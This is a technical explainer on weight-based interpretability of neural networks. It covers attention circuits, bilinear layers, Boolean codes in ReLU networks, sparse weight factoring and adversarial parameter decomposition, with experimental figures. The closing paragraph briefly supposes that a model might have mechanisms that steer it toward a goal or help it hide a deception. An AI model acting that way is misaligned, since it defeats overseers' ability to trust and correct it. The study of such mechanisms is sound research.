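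In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, x and s are token embeddings, ignoring position. Multiplying the circuits by the embedding and output matrices turns them into two tables of token pairs. One gives the score between each current token and each earlier token. The other gives how much attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. The model's logits are the sum of these effects over all heads, plus a direct contribution from the current token, which accounts for pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

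These tables can reveal a model's mistakes. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Its attention score depends only on "keep" and the current word, and what it copies depends only on "keep". If the head gives "keep" an attention of 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and full attention would raise "mind" and "bay" by 2 each, then both words gain 1 after either phrase. The head therefore also raises the wrong completions "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Avoiding these errors would require an interaction among all three words, which a single head cannot produce. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

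With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers also summarized the tables using eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of the output-value table means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture, which is a kind of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

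In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues estimated how much one head uses another's output from the size of the virtual weights between them, relative to the sizes of the heads' own matrices. In one model, the only large values connected a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, to the keys of several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads were induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The researchers later corrected their figure of these values because of a software bug. Their account of what the heads do has independent support, though, because the heads still attended to the right place when tested on repeated sequences of random tokens.

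The weights alone are not enough to predict how much attention a token receives, because the head converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, so each share depends on all the other tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. They understand how the model produces an answer, but nobody could keep all of its contents in mind. Their model also leaves out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

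### Why MLP layers are harder

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) gives two reasons why a neuron's nonlinear function makes the weights of an MLP layer hard to interpret.

A nonlinear activation function such as ReLU can create interactions among any number of inputs. An example is the neuron y = ReLU(a + b + c − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. When c is 0, y is a AND b, and the interaction I between a and b is 1. When c is 1, y is a + b, and I is 0. A table of pairwise interactions cannot describe this neuron, because the entry for a and b would have to change with c. A complete description of a neuron with 30 inputs could need a term for each of about a billion combinations of inputs.

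The other reason is that the function acts on each neuron separately, while features are usually spread across many neurons. Suppose a feature's strength is the sum of two neurons' values. If those values are 1 and −1 before the ReLU, the sum is 0 before it and 1 after it. If both values are 0, the sum is 0 before and after. The feature's strength before the ReLU therefore doesn't determine its strength afterwards, and we need the values of the individual neurons.

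### Bilinear layers

Many current language models use gated MLP layers. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. Pearce and colleagues studied models without the nonlinear function, which leaves a bilinear layer:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. This layer is still nonlinear, since it multiplies inputs together, but it only ever multiplies them in pairs. We can derive all the interactions as follows:

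1. If wₐ and vₐ are the rows of W and V for neuron a, the neuron's output is (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), which equals xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x. The matrix wₐvₐᵀ contains a weight for every pair of inputs.
2. Choose an output direction to explain, such as the logit of one answer. If neuron a contributes to it with weight uₐ, add up the neurons' matrices to get the interaction matrix Q = Σₐ uₐwₐvₐᵀ. The output in that direction is xᵀQx.
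3. Replace Q by its symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ). This leaves the output unchanged, because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number.
4. Split the symmetric matrix into its eigenvectors eₖ, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and their eigenvalues λₖ. The output is then

xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(eₖ·x)²

If inputs i and j can each be 0 or 1, the interaction between them is I = 2Qᵢⱼ, whatever the values of the other inputs. We can therefore write the table of pairwise interactions that we could not write for the ReLU neuron, and it is exact for every input to the layer. Gradient-based feature circuits give only approximations near the inputs used to compute them.

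The simplest example is y = ab, which has the same outputs as the AND unit when a and b are 0 or 1. Here W has the row (1, 0) and V the row (0, 1), so the product wvᵀ has a single 1 off the diagonal. Its symmetric part has 0 on the diagonal and ½ in both other places, which gives I = 2 × ½ = 1. The eigenvalues are +½, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −½, for (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²:

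| a | b | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |

A single input activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. When both inputs are present, only the positive eigenvector contributes.

Eigenvectors do not interact, so researchers can study their contributions separately and ignore those with small eigenvalues. However, because each contribution is a square, x and −x have the same effect. An eigenvector can therefore respond to two different image patterns, one matching its positive regions and the other its negative regions. For example, some eigenvectors for the digit 1 respond to strokes with different slants.

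### Evidence from digits

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. They used each digit's logit as the output direction and converted the eigenvectors into images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors responded to signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right.

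Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors for each digit in a network with 300 dimensions, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across networks of the same size trained from different starting weights, with cosine similarities of about 0.9.

The eigenvectors also exposed a weakness in networks trained without added noise, where they emphasised pixels near the edge of the image that real digits rarely use. Pearce and colleagues used this to construct a pattern by hand, without any training or running the network. Adding the pattern to the edge of an image made the network misclassify digits more often than adding a random rearrangement of it did. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers.

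Pearce and colleagues also tried to recover a hidden rule from a public interpretability challenge. A network had learned to label an image "true" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, in which light and dark are reversed. Earlier researchers had found this rule using several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. But their method could not analyse the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear. The rule also suited the method unusually well, since a squared match responds to both a picture and its negative.

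### Negation in a language model

Language models don't take pixels as input, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after the MLP layers. Each output feature has an interaction matrix Q. When two input features with directions f and g both have strength 1, their interaction is 2fᵀQg.

They illustrate this with a hand-picked negation circuit in a 6-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on the TinyStories dataset of children's stories. The circuit's output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so the output feature behaves like the AND unit.

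The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues much larger in magnitude than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, which is nearly the pattern of y = ab. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature shifts the balance toward the positive one. The output computed from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 when the feature was active. The two eigenvectors therefore explain about 44% and 58% of the variance (the squared correlations), capturing the main pattern but missing much of the detail.

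Pearce and colleagues also tested many other features, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. Even one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with an output feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs. The approximation is therefore better at predicting how strongly an active feature activates than whether a feature is active.

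The result also depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The interaction matrix is computed from the weights, but whether it looks simple depends on output features learned from data.

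### The limits of bilinear layers

This method only works on models with bilinear layers, which few of today's models have. Using these layers seems to raise the loss only slightly, at least in small models. After the same number of passes through the data, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the kind of gated layer common in current models. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change. Conversion is far less demanding than weight-sparse training, but the method still finds interactions in the converted model, and the original may have computed some things differently.

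Depth causes another problem because two consecutive bilinear layers can multiply four inputs together, so the interaction between two of them again depends on the others. Pearce and colleagues handled this in a two-layer digit network by using each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With 300 dimensions, this gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and a third layer would give 27 million. Pearce's team considers this approach unlikely to be useful for realistic language models. Researchers can instead analyse one layer at a time, but they then need meaningful output directions for every layer, which currently come from sparse autoencoders.

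Eigenvectors also must be perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap. Suppose a layer computes (f·x)² + (g·x)², where f and g are feature directions of length 1 with f·g = 0.6. The eigenvectors of the layer's matrix point along f + g and f − g, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The decomposition reproduces the output exactly, but neither eigenvector matches a feature direction. Pearce and colleagues expect this mismatch to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest looking for a sparse set of overlapping directions in the weights instead.

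As with the fixed products between transcoder features, some entries of the interaction matrix may be interference weights that never matter on real text, and we cannot identify these entries from the weights alone.

### Boolean formulas in ReLU networks

ReLU layers may be easier to interpret if the network computes something simple. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied small ReLU networks trained on Boolean formulas. They looked mainly at the signs of the weights and much less at their sizes.

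The central idea is feature channel coding. To compute "x₃ and x₁₁", a network gives both inputs positive weights on the same set of neurons, which form the code for that pair. Each of these neurons computes roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), which is the AND unit when b is 1. Codes for different pairs can share some neurons, but not too many.

In one example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons learned to answer "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were true. Adler and colleagues sorted the neurons by whether they raised or lowered the final output. The two inputs in each pair had almost identical weights on the neurons that raised it. For example, the paired inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs x₃ and x₄, from different pairs, shared only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produced a much weaker signal.

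The neurons that lowered the output corrected for this overlap. They tended to have weights of opposite signs for the two inputs in a pair, so the inputs cancelled if both were true. Neuron 3, for example, had positive weights from both x₃ and x₄ but weights of opposite signs from x₃ and x₁₁, so it lowered the output much more for the wrong pair (x₃ and x₄) than for the right one (x₃ and x₁₁).

The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough to give each pair its own neuron, but training still produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suspect this is because many more solutions have overlapping codes than don't. If so, polysemantic neurons can occur even when a network has enough neurons to avoid them.

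The formula could also be recovered from the first layer's weights alone. The method ignored the weights' signs, matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own, and treated the two as a pair. This almost always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to perform well. The result is impressive, but it was already known that the formula consisted of pairs.

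The signs of the weights do not always distinguish an AND from an OR, because both can have the same positive weights and differ only in the bias, the constant that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. For neurons that raised the output, the average bias was −0.61 in networks trained on the paired formulas and 0.008 in networks trained on a plain OR of all inputs. A network can also learn a different formula from the one the researchers had in mind. When the task was an AND of several ORs, the network checked whether both inputs in any pair were false, and answered "false" if so. The two formulas are logically equivalent, so the difference was visible only in the weights.

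### How many codes fit?

Adler and colleagues then used longer formulas made of four-input clauses to study how many codes fit into a layer. For each clause, they counted the output-raising neurons with positive weights on all four inputs. Networks with 64 hidden neurons and four clauses had about 14 such neurons per clause, compared with about two expected if signs were random and equally likely.

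A simple estimate shows where the space runs out. Let the layer have j neurons and ℓ inputs, and let the formula have k clauses. About half of the neurons raise the output, and about half of their weights are positive, which leaves jℓ/4 positive weights. Each code needs four of them on every neuron it uses. The average number of neurons per clause is therefore at most about

jℓ / (16k)

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this gives 2, almost exactly the value in the trained networks. Errors started to appear when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2. This is good evidence that the networks depend on these codes, although longer formulas may also make other things harder.

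The same pattern appeared in a simple vision task, where a network had to detect four consecutive ones in a row of 128 inputs. On average, about 13 neurons coded for each position. Adler and colleagues wrote a program that used only these codes and the neurons' activations. It missed 7.7% of the true cases and wrongly accepted 6.8% of the false ones, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% for the full network. The codes therefore explain most but not all of the network's behaviour, which is unsurprising since the program ignored the neurons that lower the output.

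Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, whose inputs were already meaningful. In deeper networks, the inputs to most layers are overlapping codes from the layer before, so researchers would have to separate these codes first. Adler and colleagues propose a way to do this layer by layer, but their work is preliminary.

### Factoring the weights of an ordinary model

Large pretrained models have neither bilinear layers nor Boolean inputs. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, therefore look for simpler units within their existing weight matrices. They approximate a matrix W by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

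W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The unit computes a number from a few entries of the input vector, then adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a few entries of the output. Researchers can rank the units by their effect on a task and ablate them, as they would with features.

To find A and B, Yan and colleagues limit the total number of nonzero entries and alternate between improving A and improving B. They normally minimise the error on activations from a small sample of text, but one version uses no text and minimises the difference between W and AB directly. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the version without text came closer to the weights, with a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415. The version fitted to activations still predicted text better, since the weights alone don't show which errors will matter on real inputs.

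In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced one MLP matrix and compared circuits for four tasks, including the Mary and John task. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a parameter decomposition method when the replacements predicted text about equally well. Fitting the factors also took less than 1% as much data. The researchers found the same advantage when they replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

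Counting connections favours sparse units. As a check, Yan and colleagues also split the GPT-2 matrix into dense units that reproduced it exactly, and these needed more connections for the same performance. Factoring alone therefore does not produce small circuits. However, a circuit with few connections may still have units that people cannot understand.

They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Errors accumulated across the layers, so they had to train the nonzero values further while keeping the other values at zero. The table compares the result with a model of the same size that they trained to be sparse from the start.

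| Model | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factored matrices | 4.19 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Factored matrices after further training | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2.884 billion tokens | 3.45 |

This takes much less compute than training a sparse model from the start. However, the further training makes the result less faithful to the original weights, because it optimizes for accurate predictions rather than agreement with those weights.

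The nonlinear functions around a matrix also remain after it is factored. Within one matrix, the units' outputs add, so any interaction has to arise elsewhere. Yan and colleagues found broad interactions between units in the first MLP matrix, whose outputs pass through the nonlinear function together. They still had to run the model to measure these interactions.

For attention, the weights could be used to look for candidates. Multiplying the vectors of query and key units identified pairs with a large potential effect on the attention score, and the strongest pairs were then tested on prompts. In one head, ablating a single query unit changed an attention probability by as much as 0.775 and shifted attention sharply towards the first token. This example was selected from many candidates, so it shows that the search can find important units but not how often it does.

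The factoring is not unique either, because two factorings can approximate the same matrix about equally well while dividing it into different units. The units can change with the starting values, the sample of text, the quantity minimised and the number of nonzero entries allowed.

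## Decomposing a network's parameters into components

There are infinitely many ways to write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, and the matrix alone does not determine which is best. Parameter decomposition is a way to choose among them by testing which parts of the weights the network needs for each input. In a good decomposition, the network needs only a few parts for each input, and removing the others does not change the output.

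### Mechanisms as vectors in weight space

All the weights of a network form one long vector. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components of a decomposition add up to the network's vector. If a network had just two weights, 3 and 2, its vector (3, 2) could be decomposed into (3, 0) + (0, 2), which separates the weights, or (1, 1) + (2, 1), which divides each weight between two components. Masking individual weights can only produce decompositions of the first kind.

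Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the AI company Goodfire, regard such vectors as good candidates for a network's mechanisms if they meet four conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- On any input, the needed components still give the right output when any selection of the others stays in.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

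These conditions assume that a network does not use all of its weights on every input. This is plausible, since a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 passes nothing on, and weights that read a direction orthogonal to the current activation have no effect either. But the researchers acknowledge that one first has to accept that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms.

Any combination of components is a set of weights for the original architecture, so researchers do not have to guess the form of the computation beforehand, as they must with transcoders.

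### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and others introduced the first method of this type, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in early 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, then runs the network with only the sum of the k highest-scoring components as its weights. Training adjusts the components so that this run gives the original output, while penalties keep the sum of all components close to the original weights and each component's matrices close to low rank.

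*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD. First, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so a thousand components of a model with 67 million weights would need 67 billion numbers. Second, researchers have to choose k in advance, and APD found the right components in toy models only for a narrow range of settings. Third, APD relies on gradients, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a component, as attribution patching also shows.

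Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the replacement for APD, addresses all three problems. It splits each weight matrix into small pieces, which saves memory. It has no fixed k, because a trained function predicts how far each piece can be ablated on each input. SPD checks these predictions by ablating the pieces by random amounts, whereas APD relied on gradients. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used to test APD and in two harder ones where APD failed.

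In November 2025, other researchers applied SPD to small transformers, finding induction heads in one trained on a toy induction task and decomposing a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had measured how such decompositions perform under the most damaging ablations. When they tried SPD's random ablations on language models, an optimizer could find combinations of supposedly removable components whose ablation did much more harm than random ablations. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in 2026, adds a search for such combinations to the training.

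### How VPD works

VPD approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Given an activation vector x, subcomponent c computes V_c·x and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. It therefore depends on one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction. In a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix, a subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features that overlap in superposition can each have their own. Adding a remainder, Δ, to the sum of the subcomponents gives the original matrix exactly.

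Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text and record its activations and outputs.
2. Give the activations to a second network, the causal importance function. For every subcomponent at every token position, it returns a value g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that it can be removed, fully or partly, without affecting the output. The remainder always has the value 0.
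3. Choose a number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and position, and multiply the subcomponent by the mask m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence between its output and the original one.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce this divergence and several penalties.

The mask is always 1 if g is 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if g is 0. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The importance value g is therefore a lower limit on the mask, whereas methods that find subnetworks with learned masks use the value itself as the mask.

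Nobody can test every combination of masks, so VPD samples them in two ways. In stochastic sampling, each r is a random number. In adversarial sampling, an optimizer adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to maximize the divergence. To save time, it keeps these values from one batch to the next and updates them three times at each training step.

The complete training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

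| Loss | What it penalizes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence from the original output under random masks | Typical combinations of unimportant subcomponents are removable |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence under the adversary's masks | Damaging combinations are removable too |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions | Few subcomponents are important at any position |
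| Frequency minimality | The sum of s·log₂(1 + s), where s is a subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch | Unrelated functions get separate subcomponents |
| Remainder | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents alone add up to nearly the original weights |

Without the importance penalty, the importance function could always output 1. The penalty raises each importance g to a power p, which falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, even a g of 0.1 adds about 0.4 to the penalty, so the total is close to the number of subcomponents in use. The penalty's weight is one of the settings that need the most tuning, because too high a weight ruins the reconstruction and too low a weight leaves too many subcomponents important at once.

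The frequency penalty is new in VPD. Two unrelated functions can sometimes share one rank-one matrix, and the importance penalty does not favor separating them. A subcomponent that matters at 50 of 100 positions adds as much to that penalty as two that matter at 25 each. The frequency penalty is 50 × log₂ 51, about 284, for the single subcomponent, but 2 × 25 × log₂ 26, about 235, for the pair. The researchers had seen subcomponents with two unrelated roles, one when V_c·x was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. They do not claim that this penalty is the best choice.

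A full parameter component may involve several matrices. VPD can group subcomponents that are important at the same positions. It looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which components each input uses. One such component has subcomponents in the value matrices of two attention layers and responds to opening angle brackets. This method misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key of an induction head. The researchers seldom used it because most subcomponents were already interpretable without it.

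### Removing unimportant parts in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for using a stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once and checking that the output stays the same.

Components can cancel each other. Suppose the output is 5 + 3a − 3b, where a is 1 if component A is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is defined the same way for component B. The table compares this example with the AND and OR units.

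| Case | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Needed under the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | Both |
| AND unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| OR unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | One of the two |

Removing both members of the cancelling pair leaves the output at 5, so they would appear unimportant in a test that only removes them together. The strict test also removes each one separately, which shows that both matter. The interaction I between them is 2 × 5 − 2 − 8 = 0, so the weaker test can give the wrong answer even when components do not interact.

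Even under the strict test, VPD can class a backup component as unimportant on inputs where the main component works. In the OR row, if A stays in, the output is 1 whatever happens to B, so the solution with the fewest important components marks either A or B as important and the other as removable.

The other reason is that a decomposition can pass the weaker test by memorizing. Suppose a network has one weight, computes y = 2x, and has three training inputs. A decomposition could give each input its own component with the value 2, and add a leftover component of −4 that is never important. The four values add up to 2, and each input needs only its own component to get the right answer. But this decomposition is a lookup table that could be built from the network's outputs alone. It fails the strict test because keeping another input's component as well makes the weight 4 and doubles the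 output.

The same requirement is supposed to let researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second prompt. The components found only in the second set could be removed on the first prompt, so keeping them should not disrupt the output there, and the union of the two sets should explain the output on both prompts. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations until they covered the whole network.

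### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile text dataset. They left out the embeddings and decomposed the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were alive at the end, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. An average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, had an importance above 0 at a given position.

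The decomposed model's loss on new text depends on which parts of it are kept. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| What stays in | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
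| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 puts the model back where it was after about an eighth of its training, so much of what it learned late is missing from the 205 subcomponents. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-entry sparse autoencoder put that model back at about 10% of its training. VPD's figures are therefore respectable for a whole model, although comparisons between different models are rough.

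The decomposition also took a lot of compute, using 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's own training. Based on its published dimensions, the importance function has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it was trained to explain. This function does not compute the model's outputs, but it determines which components count as important on a given input, and the researchers did not interpret it.

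### Comparison with transcoders

When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did with the same number of active units. This held for three ways of counting the units. But VPD is trained to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output, so VPD has an advantage in a test of the final output.

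Training the transcoders on the final output as well removed VPD's advantage. The best transcoders then raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active features per layer, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions they had been trained for. Some were trained on the original residual stream, and others on a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested with such errors present, and the second kind raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on the original stream. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. These transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers do not do.

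Unlike the transcoders, VPD did not split its units when more subcomponents were available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the original (under a stricter definition of "in use" than the one used for the figure of 10,000). This fits the argument about memorizing, since narrow copies of one mechanism would disturb the output whenever several were left in.

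VPD's subcomponents vary between runs, even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read. Ordinary transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61. Transcoders trained on the final output did no better than VPD, so the training objective may be part of the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the variation matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. But the variation makes it harder to claim that any one decomposition contains the network's mechanisms.

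### Attention across several heads

VPD treats the matrices of all the heads in a layer as one, so a subcomponent can extend over several heads, and most do. In head h, the attention score between the current vector x and an earlier vector s is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

(V_q·x) × (U_qʰ · R U_kʰ) × (V_k·s)

Here Uʰ is the part of U that belongs to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. As with pairs of features, each term is entirely an interaction between the two. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance.

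One pair of query and key subcomponents in the second attention layer accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important at 97% of positions and the key subcomponent at nearly 100%, and their middle factor is large only at short distances. One head in this layer is a typical previous token head, but the same pair also acts in several others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. This is good causal evidence that the behaviour belongs to the layer as a whole, so analysing one head at a time would have described the same behaviour several times.

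A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It reads a strong signal on most of them, but is causally important mainly after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a theorem". This is because the query produces attention only where there is a matching key, and the matching key subcomponents respond to those three words. The detector is crude, and in some texts a verb attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

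### A pronoun and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers relearned the importance values for this one prediction, with random and adversarial masks as before, and 150 subcomponents remained. The two strongest routes to "her" are easy to follow:

- Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". In the last attention layer, a value subcomponent picks up the information that she is female, and an output subcomponent delivers it at "lost". The query and key involved are important almost everywhere, so this is ordinary attention to the previous token. Removing the output subcomponent from the original model changes its first choice to "his".
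- Subcomponents in the third MLP layer recognise "lost" as a verb and raise the probability of pronouns that could follow it.

The graph for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. These 95 included the route for verbs but not the route for femaleness, as one would hope.

Adversarial masks lowered the probability of "her" from the model's own 0.586 to 0.443, so the graph still leaves out something that matters. With only the graph's subcomponents, the probability rose to 1.000. The pruning objective rewards a high probability for "her" and does not require agreement with the model, so pruning can remove parts that favour other words. Without the adversary, pruning gives a much smaller and more misleading graph, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a warning about learned masks in general.

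We can calculate an interaction from a second example. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent in the fourth MLP layer lowers this to 0.158, removing one in the third lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In probability, I is 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.19, a clear interaction. In log odds, the drops are 1.86 and 1.32 separately and 3.22 together, so the two effects nearly add, even though one of the graphs shows the third-layer subcomponent feeding into the fourth layer.

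Like the edges in transcoder graphs, these edges do not show such details. The researchers have begun to study how subcomponents combine inside MLP neurons. Their first results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, perhaps because subcomponents that interacted with many others would be hard to remove freely. They call this far from definitive.

### Editing emoticons by hand

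If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly active on other colons. They replaced the direction it writes with the output direction of the letter "o", to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

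The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. Trained on 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. Trained on 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no training of its own, but the comparison does not show that it is better when examples are available. The researchers also chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons, which may have favored the manual edit. But they used the subcomponent to help pick LoRA's training examples, so LoRA also relied on the decomposition for its labels.

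### How robust is the decomposition?

The claim that unimportant subcomponents are removable in any combination is the heart of the method, and it holds only up to a point. For a final test, the researchers started a new adversary and gave it more and more steps to find harmful masks:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
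| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 320 steps, the masked model gives almost no probability to the words the original model predicts, even though the adversary changed only what the importance function scores as removable.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every possible attack. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are irrelevant to an input, but half of them add 0.01 to a logit and half subtract 0.01, as may happen with superposition. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and random masks typically move it by about 0.09. An adversary that removes only the negative half moves it by 5, but it would be odd to call all 1,000 important for that reason.

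This defence explains less of the table than it may seem to, because noise of this kind differs from one input to the next, and the adversary in the test had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch. The researchers imposed that rule so that the adversary would have to find systematic faults. They accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect training with better adversaries to help.

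Nobody knows how much robustness is enough. The researchers suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to make when they study or edit a model, which are unlikely to resemble the result of 320 steps of optimization. That is reasonable for a small edit but less reassuring for the plan to merge many local explanations into a global one. The researchers say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for this.

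### Mechanisms that are always in use

One objection to the approach is that it relies on sparsity, because it distinguishes two mechanisms using tokens on which only one of them matters. But some of the mechanisms people most want to find, such as one that steers a model towards a goal or helps it hide a deception, might be active on a large share of tokens.

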